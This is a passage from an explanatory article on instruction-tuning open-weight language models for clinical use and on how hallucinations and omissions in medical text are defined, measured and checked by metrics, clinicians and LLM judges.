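# Instruction tuning of open-weight language models to reduce hallucination in clinical text

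## What is hallucination in medical text, and why tune open-weight models?

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on examples that each contain an instruction, often an input text, and the desired answer. Hospitals and researchers apply it to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on local machines and train further, partly in the hope that the tuned models will hallucinate less. A hallucination is a generated statement that the given source does not support or that is medically false, such as an allergy that appears nowhere in the patient's record or a drug dose outside every guideline.

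*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) includes a global survey of 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination and 84.7% thought such errors could harm patients. The sample is small, and the first figure includes anyone who has seen a single case, so it doesn't measure how often hallucinations occur.

### How a language model produces text

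A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the step until the text is complete. For a text of m tokens, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) expresses the log-probability under a model D as a sum over these steps:

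log D(t₁ … tₘ) = Σᵢ log D(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The calculation is the same for a patient's real dose as for a merely plausible one, and no step checks statements against a record or a textbook.

Developers build such a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust its parameters on an enormous body of text so that it assigns a higher probability to the tokens that come next. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow requests. In the second, post-training, they use much smaller sets of examples to shape how the model responds. Instruction tuning is part of post-training, and a hospital that downloads an open-weight model can continue the tuning from where the developer stopped.

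Pretraining causes some hallucination even when the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by comparing generation with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A language model can do this sorting if we accept only the statements to which it gives a high enough probability, so generating valid text is at least as hard as sorting. Roughly, the error rate in generation is at least twice the error rate in sorting. Models make errors in both tasks when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the base model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. The dose that a particular patient takes also follows no pattern and normally appears nowhere in the training text, so a model without the patient's record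 can get it right only by luck.

The second stage could teach abstention, which means declining to answer or stating uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstention. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

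### Unfaithful statements and false ones

The definition of hallucination covers both faithfulness and factuality. Faithfulness means that a text agrees with the source the model received, such as a patient record, and factuality means that it agrees with medical knowledge, whether or not there was a source.

An invented discharge note shows the difference. Suppose the record lists type 2 diabetes, treatment with metformin (a common diabetes drug) at no stated dose, and an allergy to penicillin. The model drafts this:

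> Allergic to penicillin. Continue metformin 500 mg twice daily. The maximum dose of metformin is 5,000 mg a day.

The dose of 500 mg twice daily is unfaithful because the record contains no dose. It may be harmless, since *Metformin, chronic nephropathy and lactic acidosis*, a review for kidney specialists, gives 500 to 850 mg two or three times a day as the usual starting dose, and the patient may well take exactly 500 mg twice daily. But it could be harmful if the patient has poor kidney function. The review limits patients with markedly reduced kidney function to less than 1 g a day and rules out the drug below a further threshold. The next doctor can't tell from the wording that the dose has no source.

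The last sentence of the draft is false. *Glucophage XR Dosage* on Drugs.com lists US adult limits of 2,550 mg a day for ordinary tablets and 2,000 mg for extended-release ones. The kidney review gives a limit of 3,000 mg for people with normal kidney function. None of these limits is close to 5,000 mg. The sentence is also unfaithful, because the record doesn't include a maximum.

A text can also be faithful to its source and still be false. If a nurse had mistyped the dose in the record as 5,000 mg and the model had copied it, the draft would match the record but endanger the patient.

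The opposite case is a statement that is true but absent from the source, which Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call a factual hallucination in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Trained annotators marked up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles for the study and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the machine-written ones. Most of these summaries added material that was not in the article, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. The systems were primitive by present standards, so the percentages are of historical interest. Maynez and colleagues still defended true additions when they improve a summary. That is reasonable for a news story, where background knowledge can supply the year of an election, but the dose on a patient's medication list has to come from the record.

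Many papers use a second pair of terms to separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add to it or, in some papers, contradict outside knowledge. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap between the two pairs as a sign that the field is still settling its categories. Readers comparing studies need to check how each one defines these terms.

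Telling invention from inference is harder than defining the terms. Doctors infer all the time when they write notes. For example, a patient describes burning pain in the upper abdomen after meals and six months of daily ibuprofen, and the note lists peptic ulcer disease as a working diagnosis, though nobody said those words. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, tested how much the measured hallucination rate depends on how such cases are treated. They scored model-written notes for 100 doctor-patient conversations twice with an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's output. When the judge had to flag everything not explicitly stated in the conversation, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it accepted paraphrases and medically reasonable inferences, the rate was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

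Changing the grading cut the hallucination rate from about a third to under a tenth while the model's output stayed the same. The definition alone may not explain the whole drop, because the second judge could also consult a medical knowledge base. The team also works for Augnito, a vendor in this market that benefits from the lower figure. The metformin dose would fail under both rules, because even the lenient one requires the judge to flag any specific drug, dose, frequency or duration that has no equivalent in the conversation.

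### Why omission counts too

If the draft leaves out the penicillin allergy, it contains no invented facts, but the error could still kill the patient. This error is called an omission, which means that an important fact in the source or reference is missing from the generated text. "Important" also has to be defined. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions for patients, limits the term to information necessary for safe and effective care.

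Evaluations of hallucination also need to count omissions, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to invent something. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything and so makes no errors. In the same way, a blank discharge note would contain no hallucinations but would omit everything about the patient.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest hand count of hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes. A language model wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes sentence by sentence, with two doctors to each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts,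 the notes left out 1,712 (3.45%) that mattered clinically.

The two percentages have different denominators, so the raw counts of serious errors are more informative. The doctors rated an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They found 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they made up most of the major errors. One change to the prompt, the written instruction given to the model, reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor. Asgari and colleagues work at Tortus AI, a company that sells note-writing software. Their overall rates pool all 18 set-ups, so they do not describe any single version of the system. The set-ups include the unadjusted first one and one that produced 25 major hallucinations,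 compared with 4 in an earlier set-up.

### Two tasks

Medical language models do two quite different jobs, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

The first is writing from a supplied record. The model receives a chart or the transcript of a visit and produces a discharge summary, a visit note or instructions for the patient. This is already routine in some hospitals. In a nine-week pilot that Nadalini and colleagues (2026) ran at a Dutch academic hospital, 25 residents and physician assistants generated 379 draft discharge summaries inside the record system. They copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, and the researchers could trace model-written content in 29.1% of the final discharge letters. If the doctor misses an invented sentence in a draft, it enters the record, and the next doctor will take it for an observation.

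Faithfulness is the main concern in this task, and a checker can assess it by comparing the generated text with its source. For that reason, *CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting hallucinations in discharge summaries, looks only for statements that conflict with the patient's own record.

The second task is answering health questions from what the model's parameters retain of its training text. There is no source to be faithful to, so only factuality applies. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, calls for answers that are both correct and verifiable against established clinical knowledge, with each claim traceable to a journal article, a guideline or a trusted database. The evaluator has to choose that reference, and references differ, as the metformin limits of 2,550 mg and 3 g show.

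Copying facts from a chart and answering medical questions also take different skills. Copying a dose correctly takes little medical knowledge, and a model with extensive medical knowledge can still attach the dose to the wrong drug. Training on medical questions and answers could therefore improve a model's answers while leaving its copying no more accurate, or even less accurate.

### Why hospitals run models on their own machines

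The best-performing models are mostly available only as paid online services. A hospital that uses one has to send patient data to another company's computers, under a contract the law permits. With an open-weight model, the data can stay on the hospital's own computers. University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany runs a model on site, and Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, give privacy and security rules for sensitive data as a reason for such systems.

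The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels have gone further by building an assistant into Epic, their electronic record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the assistant, which uses Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): when someone asks a question, the software fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model. These include the patient's notes and reports, letters from other Brussels hospitals and medical literature. The assistant sends no patient data outside the hospital's network.

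After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations, and 561 used it at least once a week. Looking up specific information made up 36.8% of the conversations, summarizing 26.5%, writing notes 20.7% and supporting clinical decisions 11.0%. Most of these conversations involved working from supplied documents, the first of the two tasks.

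Local hosting also lets the hospital control which model version it uses, whereas an outside supplier can change or withdraw a model when it chooses. At Saint-Luc, staff first test a new model on medical exam questions and internal tasks, and then a group of physicians tries it in practice for a fixed period. Only after this trial does the hospital release the model to everyone or send it back. The hospital can trace each answer to the exact version that produced it.

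Cost is a weaker argument for open-weight models than it may seem. Saint-Luc paid $400,000 for its server, which also handles clinical coding and research, and Griot and colleagues concede that most hospitals could not afford it. They estimate that hardware for smaller models costs under $50,000, and they consider such models comparable for many retrieval and summarization tasks.

These figures don't show how often the assistant hallucinates, because users rated few of its answers. Physicians rated 47 of 815 answers during the pilot, and users rated fewer than 1% after the hospital-wide launch. In the pilot, the most common reason for a bad rating was omission, with six cases. Physicians reported one hallucination, in which a summary said the team was considering palliative care although the notes didn't mention it. The physician remarked that this was true anyway, so the statement was unfaithful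 to the notes but correct.

### What tuning is supposed to add

Small models can run on a $50,000 server instead of a $400,000 one, which is much of the reason for interest in tuning. Developers now make some of them for medicine, including Google's MedGemma 2, an open model for servers and offline devices announced on 3 December (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*). But small models have tended to make more mistakes. In *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025), the older small model Phi3 produced 150 unsupported and 111 contradicted facts in 100 summaries of discharge reports.

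Hospitals have the data to train an open-weight model further, because their archives hold years of records together with the summaries doctors wrote from them. Methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, reduce the computing enough for a hospital to manage. A small model that handles one kind of document only needs to learn the format and keep to the facts in the record, rather than learn all of medicine, and thousands of examples should teach it both.

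Results so far give reason to doubt that tuning reduces hallucination. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found hallucination rates of 23 to 25% in four tuned models that summarized reports of clot removal after stroke, often because the summary named the wrong side or the wrong vessel. Those rates don't show whether tuning helped unless they are compared with the same models' rates before tuning. Rates from different studies aren't directly comparable either. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summarization, cites published figures from 1.47% to 61.6%, a range that reflects differences in documents, models and counting rules. Judging whether tuning reduces invented statements without simply leaving more out therefore requires a reliable way to measure both.

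## How are hallucinations counted against a reference?

Researchers count hallucinations by comparing a generated text with a reference, such as the patient's record, a textbook passage or a doctor's written answer. The fastest methods score how similar the two texts are. Others split the output into individual claims and check each one, and the slowest have clinicians read the output and mark the errors. The same text can score well by one method and badly by another, so a reported reduction in hallucinations is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

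### Overlap with a reference text

ROUGE, a standard score for summaries, counts the words that a generated text shares with a reference text. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the generated text that matches the reference) with recall (the share of the reference that the generated text matches):

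F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures only precision. It compares sequences of one to four words and lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of spelling. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and the software pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text.

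Suppose the reference reads "The CT scan showed no evidence of pulmonary embolism", meaning no clot in the lungs, and the model drops the word "no". All eight words it wrote occur in the nine-word reference, so precision is 1, recall is 8/9 and the ROUGE-1 score is 0.94 out of 1. The BLEU score is 0.61, which is high for that measure. The faithful paraphrase "There is no clot in the lungs" scores far lower, at 0.25 on ROUGE-1 and zero on BLEU, because it shares only "no" and "the" with the reference.

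An output with the wrong dose can also score high. If the reference reads "Take metformin 500 mg twice daily with meals" and the output has 5,000 mg, seven of the eight words match and ROUGE-1 is 0.88. In a hundred-word summary, the same mistake would lower the score by about 0.01.

BERTScore handles the paraphrase better because it can match "clot" with "embolism". But it does little to penalize the missing "no", since every remaining word still has a near-identical match in the reference.

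These scores also depend on who wrote the reference. For clinical summaries, the reference is usually a doctor's summary, not the record. A model can therefore score higher by repeating what doctors habitually write, whether or not the record supports it.

### Checking claims one at a time

A method that tests single facts can catch the missing "no". Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each generated text into atomic claims, which are short statements that hold one fact each, and look up every claim in a chosen reference. The score of an answer is the share of its claims that the reference supports:

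FActScore = supported claims / all claims in the answer

A model's score is the average over the answers it gives. Splitting sentences into individual facts matters because a single sentence often mixes truth and error. In the biographies ChatGPT wrote for the study, 40% of sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. Human annotators checked the biographies against Wikipedia and gave ChatGPT a score of 58%.

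The score does not penalize omissions, and it excludes prompts that the model declines to answer. It also does not reflect differences in length. Two small open-weight models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca averaged 17 claims per biography and Vicuna 46. That amounts to about 10 unsupported claims per biography for Alpaca and about 27 for Vicuna. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals alongside the score.

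The calculation assumes that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the reference doesn't contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but patient records don't. Clinicians can disagree about whether a diagnosis is a fair inference from the symptoms. An invented penicillin allergy matters more than an invented remark about the patient's appetite, but the score counts them equally. An admission note may also list a drug that a later note stops.

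An unsupported claim may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported in the output of Perplexity AI, a search-based system. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the annotators had relied on information being absent from a page, such as a film missing from an actor's page. Three were annotation mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong.

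Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, work in the opposite direction. They start from the statements in a doctor's answer and test what the model's answer does with each one. The questions are real ones that patients asked on K Health, an online clinic that employs the researchers. Its doctors answered 201 of them, split the answers into 1,589 statements, and marked 892 of these as "must have", meaning that a medically accurate answer has to include them. The rest are "nice to have". Two measures follow:

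Comprehensiveness = must-have statements that the answer contains / all must-have statements

Hallucination = number of reference statements, of either kind, that the answer contradicts

The second measure is a count of the reference statements an answer contradicts. *OLAPH* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) divides this count by the number of reference statements to get a share, and uses the measure to train models to prefer their more accurate answers. The best system in *K-QA* has a hallucination score of 15.4, which works out as contradictions per hundred answers, though it looks like a percentage of statements. The system contradicted about 30 of some 1,500 statements, or 2%.

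One contradiction concerned a patient's question about two drugs, Buspar for anxiety and Zoloft for depression. The doctor warned that the combination may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The model's answer was that there were no known major interactions. The measure catches this false reassurance only because the doctor mentioned the risk. It can penalize only false statements that conflict with something in the reference, although Manes and colleagues write that it discourages false medical statements of any sort. An invented dose, for example, goes unnoticed if the doctor's answer gives no dose.

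FActScore has the reverse weakness, because it penalizes a true claim that the reference lacks.

### One answer, three hallucination rates

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A patient asks how to take metformin, and the doctor's reference answer contains six statements. They cover what the drug treats, taking it with food, early side effects, kidney disease, not stopping without advice, and the maximum dose of 2,550 mg a day. The model's answer contains ten claims:

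| Claims in the model's answer | Number | Unsupported | Contradicts the reference | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the reference supports | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The maximum dose is 5,000 mg a day" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Long-term use can lower vitamin B12" (true, but not in the reference) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Heavy drinking is safe with metformin" (false, and not in the reference) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
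| Total | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rate | | 3 of 10 claims = 30% | 1 of 6 reference statements = 17% | 2 of 10 claims = 20% |

The FActScore is 70%, so the unsupported rate is 30%. The K-QA measure is 1 as a count, or 17% as a share of the six reference statements. Neither measure gives the share of claims that are false, which is 20%. If four of the six reference statements are must-haves and the answer contains all of them except the maximum dose, its comprehensiveness is 75%.

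Suppose tuning makes the model drop the sentence about vitamin B12 and changes nothing else. The unsupported rate falls from 30% to 22%, because two of nine claims are now unsupported. The K-QA score stays at 17%. The share of false claims rises from 20% to 22%, because the same two errors remain in a shorter answer. A study that reported only the unsupported rate would appear to show less hallucination, although the patient would have lost a useful fact and still received both dangerous errors.

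The unsupported rate matters when a model writes from a patient's record, and the share of false claims matters when it answers medical questions. Finding the false claims requires someone who can look up whatever the reference doesn't cover.

### Marking by clinicians

People with medical training can judge what no formula captures, such as whether a phrase is a fair inference. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) wrote a detailed protocol for these judgments in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, mainly to find out whether cleaner training text reduces hallucination. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The source for each summary was the "brief hospital course", the section of the discharge record that describes the stay. The protocol treats this section as the only truth about the patient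 but lets the summary add general advice, such as taking medications as prescribed.

Two sixth-year medical students, both already working in a hospital, marked the exact words that were wrong and gave each mark one of 11 labels. Nine labels are for unsupported facts: conditions, procedures, medications, times, locations, numbers, names, other single words and everything else. The other two are for facts that contradict the source and facts that are medically incorrect. In one example, a model wrote that a patient should raise metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day and described the patient's pneumonia as "mild". The labelers marked both the dose and the word "mild" because neither appeared in the source. They practiced on 12 examples, worked separately, and then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

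The 100 summaries written by models contained 114 hallucinations, and the 100 written by doctors contained 286. The doctors had seen the patient and the full chart, and they often included things that the hospital-course section leaves out, so their higher count doesn't mean they were careless.

Each labeler needed 12 to 18 minutes per summary but often missed hallucinations the other found. Both had marked only 59% of the hallucinations on the final list for the model-written summaries, and they had given the same label to about 60% of those. One of the two labelers, working alone, would have missed 30% of the list, and about a third of that person's original marks were dropped during the discussion.

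They agreed much better on how many hallucinations a summary contained. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their counts for the model-written summaries scored 0.83. Average counts, which studies use to compare models, are therefore more trustworthy than any single mark.

Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, ran a much larger check at the US National Institutes of Health. Their software gave paragraphs from public-domain medical textbooks to Llama-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, which wrote a question and answer from each. Medically trained annotators then compared the 5,543 question-answer pairs with their source paragraphs and flagged 1,090 (19.7%) as hallucinated, although the model had received the correct text.

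The annotators also gave 98.8% of the items the top score for what the study calls plausibility. Colelough and colleagues conclude that a non-expert reader would find nearly everything credible and be misled almost one time in five. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, because the rating scale measured relevance to general practice. The scores therefore show that the items were on topic, but not that the errors looked convincing.

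Besides invented facts, the 19.7% includes irrelevant answers and failures to follow instructions, which the study also defines as hallucinations. Lists and multiple-choice questions made up 32% of the items but about 60% of the flags. In these formats the software also had to write wrong options for the reader to reject, so some of the flags may concern badly written questions. The study reports high agreement between annotators on whether items were valid, but gives no separate figure for these two formats.

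In a second experiment, clinicians compared the answers that eight models gave to questions from this set. Models that hallucinated less tended to get better ratings for usefulness (rank correlation of −0.71), though with only eight models this could be chance. Questions phrased in the negative, such as which drug is not safe for a group of patients, produced 6 to 9% more hallucinations than the same questions phrased in the positive, so a hallucination rate also depends on how the testers worded their questions.

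### Do the automatic scores match the clinicians?

Having doctors read every output is too slow for developers who test many versions of a model, so most studies rely on automatic scores. Hegselmann and colleagues found that overlap scores and human ratings ranked the models in opposite orders. LED, an older summarization model that they had trained on 20,942 doctor-written summaries, had the best ROUGE-1 score, at 46 out of 100. GPT-4, given no examples, scored 42. Two medical students then rated 20 summaries from each system for consistency with the source, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated GPT-4 clearly higher than LED, which had a median rating of 3.

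The doctors' own summaries also had a median of 3, which explains the result. LED had learned to write like the doctors, including adding information from outside the source, and this resemblance raised its ROUGE scores. The reversal is less clear for the third model, Llama 2, because the students rated a version trained on corrected examples, while the published overlap scores are for a version trained without them.

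Hegselmann and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to find the hallucinations that the students had marked. On the model-written summaries, its best F1 score was 16 out of 100. It found about a fifth of the hallucinations, and only 13% of its flags were correct. A simpler program that searched for medical terms missing from the source scored an F1 of 6. These scores look less poor when compared with the students' agreement with each other, which had an F1 of only 44 before they discussed their marks.

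GPT-4 was best at finding errors that a reader can look up. In the doctor-written summaries, it found almost half of the contradictions and a third of the unsupported medications, but only about a tenth of the single unsupported words, such as "mild". This 2023 model had to read a whole summary and mark every error in one pass. Newer checkers split the work into smaller steps.

#### Checking a summary against the whole record

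In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a checker at Stanford from open-weight models. It splits the summary and all the patient's notes into sentences or atomic claims. For each claim in the summary, it searches the notes for the most relevant facts and passes them to an LLM judge. The judge labels the claim as supported, not supported (because the facts contradict it or support only part of it), or not addressed. In one summary, for instance, the model had written that a patient was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure, and the judge marked the claim as not supported.

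To test the checker, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements from hospital-course summaries of 100 patients. Three clinicians labeled each statement. The majority label became the standard, and further doctors settled hard cases. On model-written summaries, the checker matched this standard for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims. Pairs of clinicians matched each other for 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims.

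Chung and colleagues suggest from these numbers that the checker is better than the average clinician at this work. But the comparison favors the checker, because it is scored against a consensus, while each clinician is scored against another individual who can also be wrong. Two clinicians who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no claims, and who err independently, will agree with each other only 82% of the time. To show that the checker is better, the study would have to score individual clinicians against a consensus they took no part in.

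The test also shows where such checkers go wrong. In the same set-up, agreement on sentences was 92.7% when the search step returned 50 facts per claim, but about 73% when it returned only five. A judge that doesn't receive the right note will mark a true statement as invented. Splitting can create errors too. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out, and the splitting step produced the nonsensical claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. The checker also treats the record as true, so a mistake copied from note to note will count as support.

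*VeriFact* doesn't check for omissions. It also uses Llama 3.1 70B both to write the summaries and to judge them, which is a concern because the model may miss its own errors.

#### Agreement is lowest on the hallucinations

Other recent studies have compared LLM judges with human readers. Manes and colleagues had three physicians and GPT-4 decide whether answers contained or contradicted 402 reference statements. *ClinHallu* (2026), a test of models that reason about medical images and text, had two evaluators with medical backgrounds check a tenth of its items. *CARE* (2026), a system that flags doubtful sentences in medical summaries, compared its automatic labels with those of clinicians on three datasets. It counted only agreement on the hallucinated sentences.

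| Study | What they judged | Automatic judge and humans | Humans among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manes and colleagues | Statements in answers to patients | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| Chung and colleagues | Atomic claims in model-written summaries | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| *ClinHallu* | Hallucination labels for reasoning about images and text | 90 to 92% | 91 to 93% |
| *CARE* | Hallucinated sentences only | F1 of 0.31 to 0.56 | F1 of 0.44 to 0.80 |

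The first three rows suggest that an LLM judge is about as good as another human reader. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) also found that Gemma 4, a recent open-weight model from Google, agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which presents a system for writing case reports on rare diseases, found that its judge and clinicians agreed on factuality in 23 of 30 assessments. That test was lenient, since a 6 and an 8 out of 10 counted as agreement.

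The last row of the table is more relevant but less encouraging. Most sentences in a generated summary are fine, so a judge that approved everything would still agree with clinicians most of the time. *CARE* leaves out agreement on those sentences. Clinicians marked only 2 to 32 sentences as hallucinated per annotator in each dataset, so the scores are imprecise. On notes from doctor-patient conversations, the automatic labels caught only about half of the hallucinated sentences that clinicians marked. Agreement on omissions was better, with F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.80 on the two datasets that had enough omissions.

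The data from *VeriFact* show the same pattern among the clinicians themselves. They agreed 88.5% of the time on atomic claims in model-written summaries. When at least one of the three had labeled a claim as not supported, agreement fell to 34%, about what would result if one clinician had disagreed with the other two almost every time. Some drop is inevitable because this subset excludes the claims everyone accepted. But if clinicians reliably recognized unsupported claims, many of these cases would have been unanimous.

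*Beyond Literal Summarization* argues that part of the disagreement between LLM judges and clinicians comes from overly literal grading rules, so better instructions could narrow the gap. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, calls LLM judges unreliable at finding hallucinations in clinical summaries and says they sometimes track expert ratings less well than BERTScore does. However, the review cites a single study for both points, and the newer results in the table are better, at least for judges that check one claim at a time.

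#### Tests with manufactured errors

Because real hallucinations are rare, some researchers create them deliberately. For *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 questions with correct answers from PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research papers, and had a language model write a false answer to each. Three other models then had to choose between the true and false answers without seeing the paper. If all three chose the false answer, it was classed as "hard". On these hard cases, the best detector reached an F1 of only 0.625. A detector that calls every answer false would score 0.67 on a test where half the answers are false.

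General models detected hallucinations better than models tuned for medicine, so medical tuning alone doesn't make a model a good detector. Giving the models the relevant passage, or letting them answer "not sure", improved their scores.

The benchmark is less informative about invented clinical facts than its size suggests, because 76% of the false answers come from misreading the question and only 0.5% contain fabricated evidence. Its detectors, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also well behind current models, so their scores are a poor estimate of what a judge can do today.

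Question sets can contain errors. For *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, a practicing physician reviewed samples from four widely used sets, including PubMedQA. Some questions made no sense, and others depended on a missing photograph or heart tracing. Automatic scores still count these questions, even though no answer to them can be right or wrong.

#### What checker errors do to a comparison

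A faulty checker could still rank models correctly if it made the same errors on all of them, but Min and colleagues found that errors can differ between models. One version of their automatic checker used a small Llama model to compare claims with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It gave Perplexity AI 71.6%, against a human figure of 71.5%, but gave ChatGPT 75.4%, against a human figure of 58.3%, and so ranked the two in the wrong order. A second version, which accepted a claim only if another method also accepted it, ranked them correctly. Tuning changes how a model writes, so a checker may well make different errors on the tuned model than on the original.

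A checker's mistakes distort the measured hallucination rate more when hallucinations are rare. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in clinical notes. At that rate, 10,000 sentences would include 147 with hallucinations. A checker that is right 95% of the time, on sentences with and without hallucinations, would catch 140 of them and wrongly flag 493 other sentences. The measured rate would be 6.3%, more than four times the true rate.

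If tuning cut the true rate in half, the measured rate would fall only to 5.7%, and a small study could easily miss the change. If tuning instead removed no hallucinations but made the sentences plainer, so that the checker wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones rather than 5%, the measured rate would fall to 5.3%. That would look like a bigger improvement than halving the true rate.

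## How is an open-weight model instruction-tuned for medicine?

Instruction tuning requires an open-weight model, a file of examples and at least one graphics card. For each example, the software measures the probability the model assigns to the desired answer, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. The software doesn't check whether the answer is true or matches the patient's record, so the result depends heavily on what the examples contain.

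### The examples

Nazar (2025), in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, gives a training example for extracting diagnoses from a health record. In plainer words, it reads:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | List the patient's diagnoses from the health record. |
| Input | High blood pressure, high blood lipids, a past heart attack, chest pain on exertion, raised troponin (a sign of heart damage), and a stress test showing a moderate risk of coronary artery disease |
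| Answer | High blood pressure, high blood lipids, heart attack, coronary artery disease (moderate risk) |

The answer goes slightly beyond the input. The stress test showed a moderate risk of coronary artery disease, but the answer lists the disease among the diagnoses. A cardiologist might accept that, since this disease causes most heart attacks. But a model trained on thousands of such answers could learn to list risks as diagnoses for patients who have never had a heart attack.

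For question answering, the input is often just the patient's question, with no source to support the answer.

Developers take the answers from hospital notes, online consultations, exam explanations and stronger language models. Hospital notes come closest to the work that hospitals want done. MIMIC-Instr, a set that Nazar describes, has 400,000 examples from MIMIC-IV. About 350,000 are questions about recorded facts such as diagnoses and treatments. Its developers built these questions from templates and had GPT-3.5 rephrase them. The other 50,000 examples come from discharge summaries. The weakness of these summaries is that doctors often include facts that the model's input lacks.

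Online consultations provide real questions in patients' own words. But the doctor usually knows only what the patient typed and may fill the gaps with assumptions, and nobody can check the reply against a medical record.

Exam explanations are plentiful and mostly written by experts, although the physician's review for *Medmarks* showed that some exam questions are faulty. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (Tran and Dang, 2026) points out the more basic problem that exam questions can be answered from the text alone, while real cases often can't. A model trained only on exams will therefore see few examples in which the right response is to say that information is missing.

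Training answers from a stronger model are cheap to generate, but they can contain that model's hallucinations. For *Towards Democratizing Multilingual Large Language Models for Medicine*, Zhou, Parmar and Bhatti (2024) had GPT-4o-mini write questions and answers from medical texts, then had GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet score each pair for consistency, factual accuracy and reasoning. Such checks help, but LLM judges also miss errors.

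Synthetic records can also contain unsupported claims. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 9,250 synthetic pairs of a doctor-patient conversation and a visit note. Their LLM judge found critical unsupported claims in 9 of the 250 reference notes set aside for testing, including a drug never mentioned in the conversation. If the training notes have the same error rate, about 330 of them contain such claims.

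### The chat template

Before training, the software turns each example into a single string of tokens. For a chat model, the string follows a fixed layout, called a chat template, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) describes the three usual roles: "system" for general directions, "user" for the request and "assistant" for the reply. The instruction and input normally go into the system and user turns, and the answer goes into the assistant turn.

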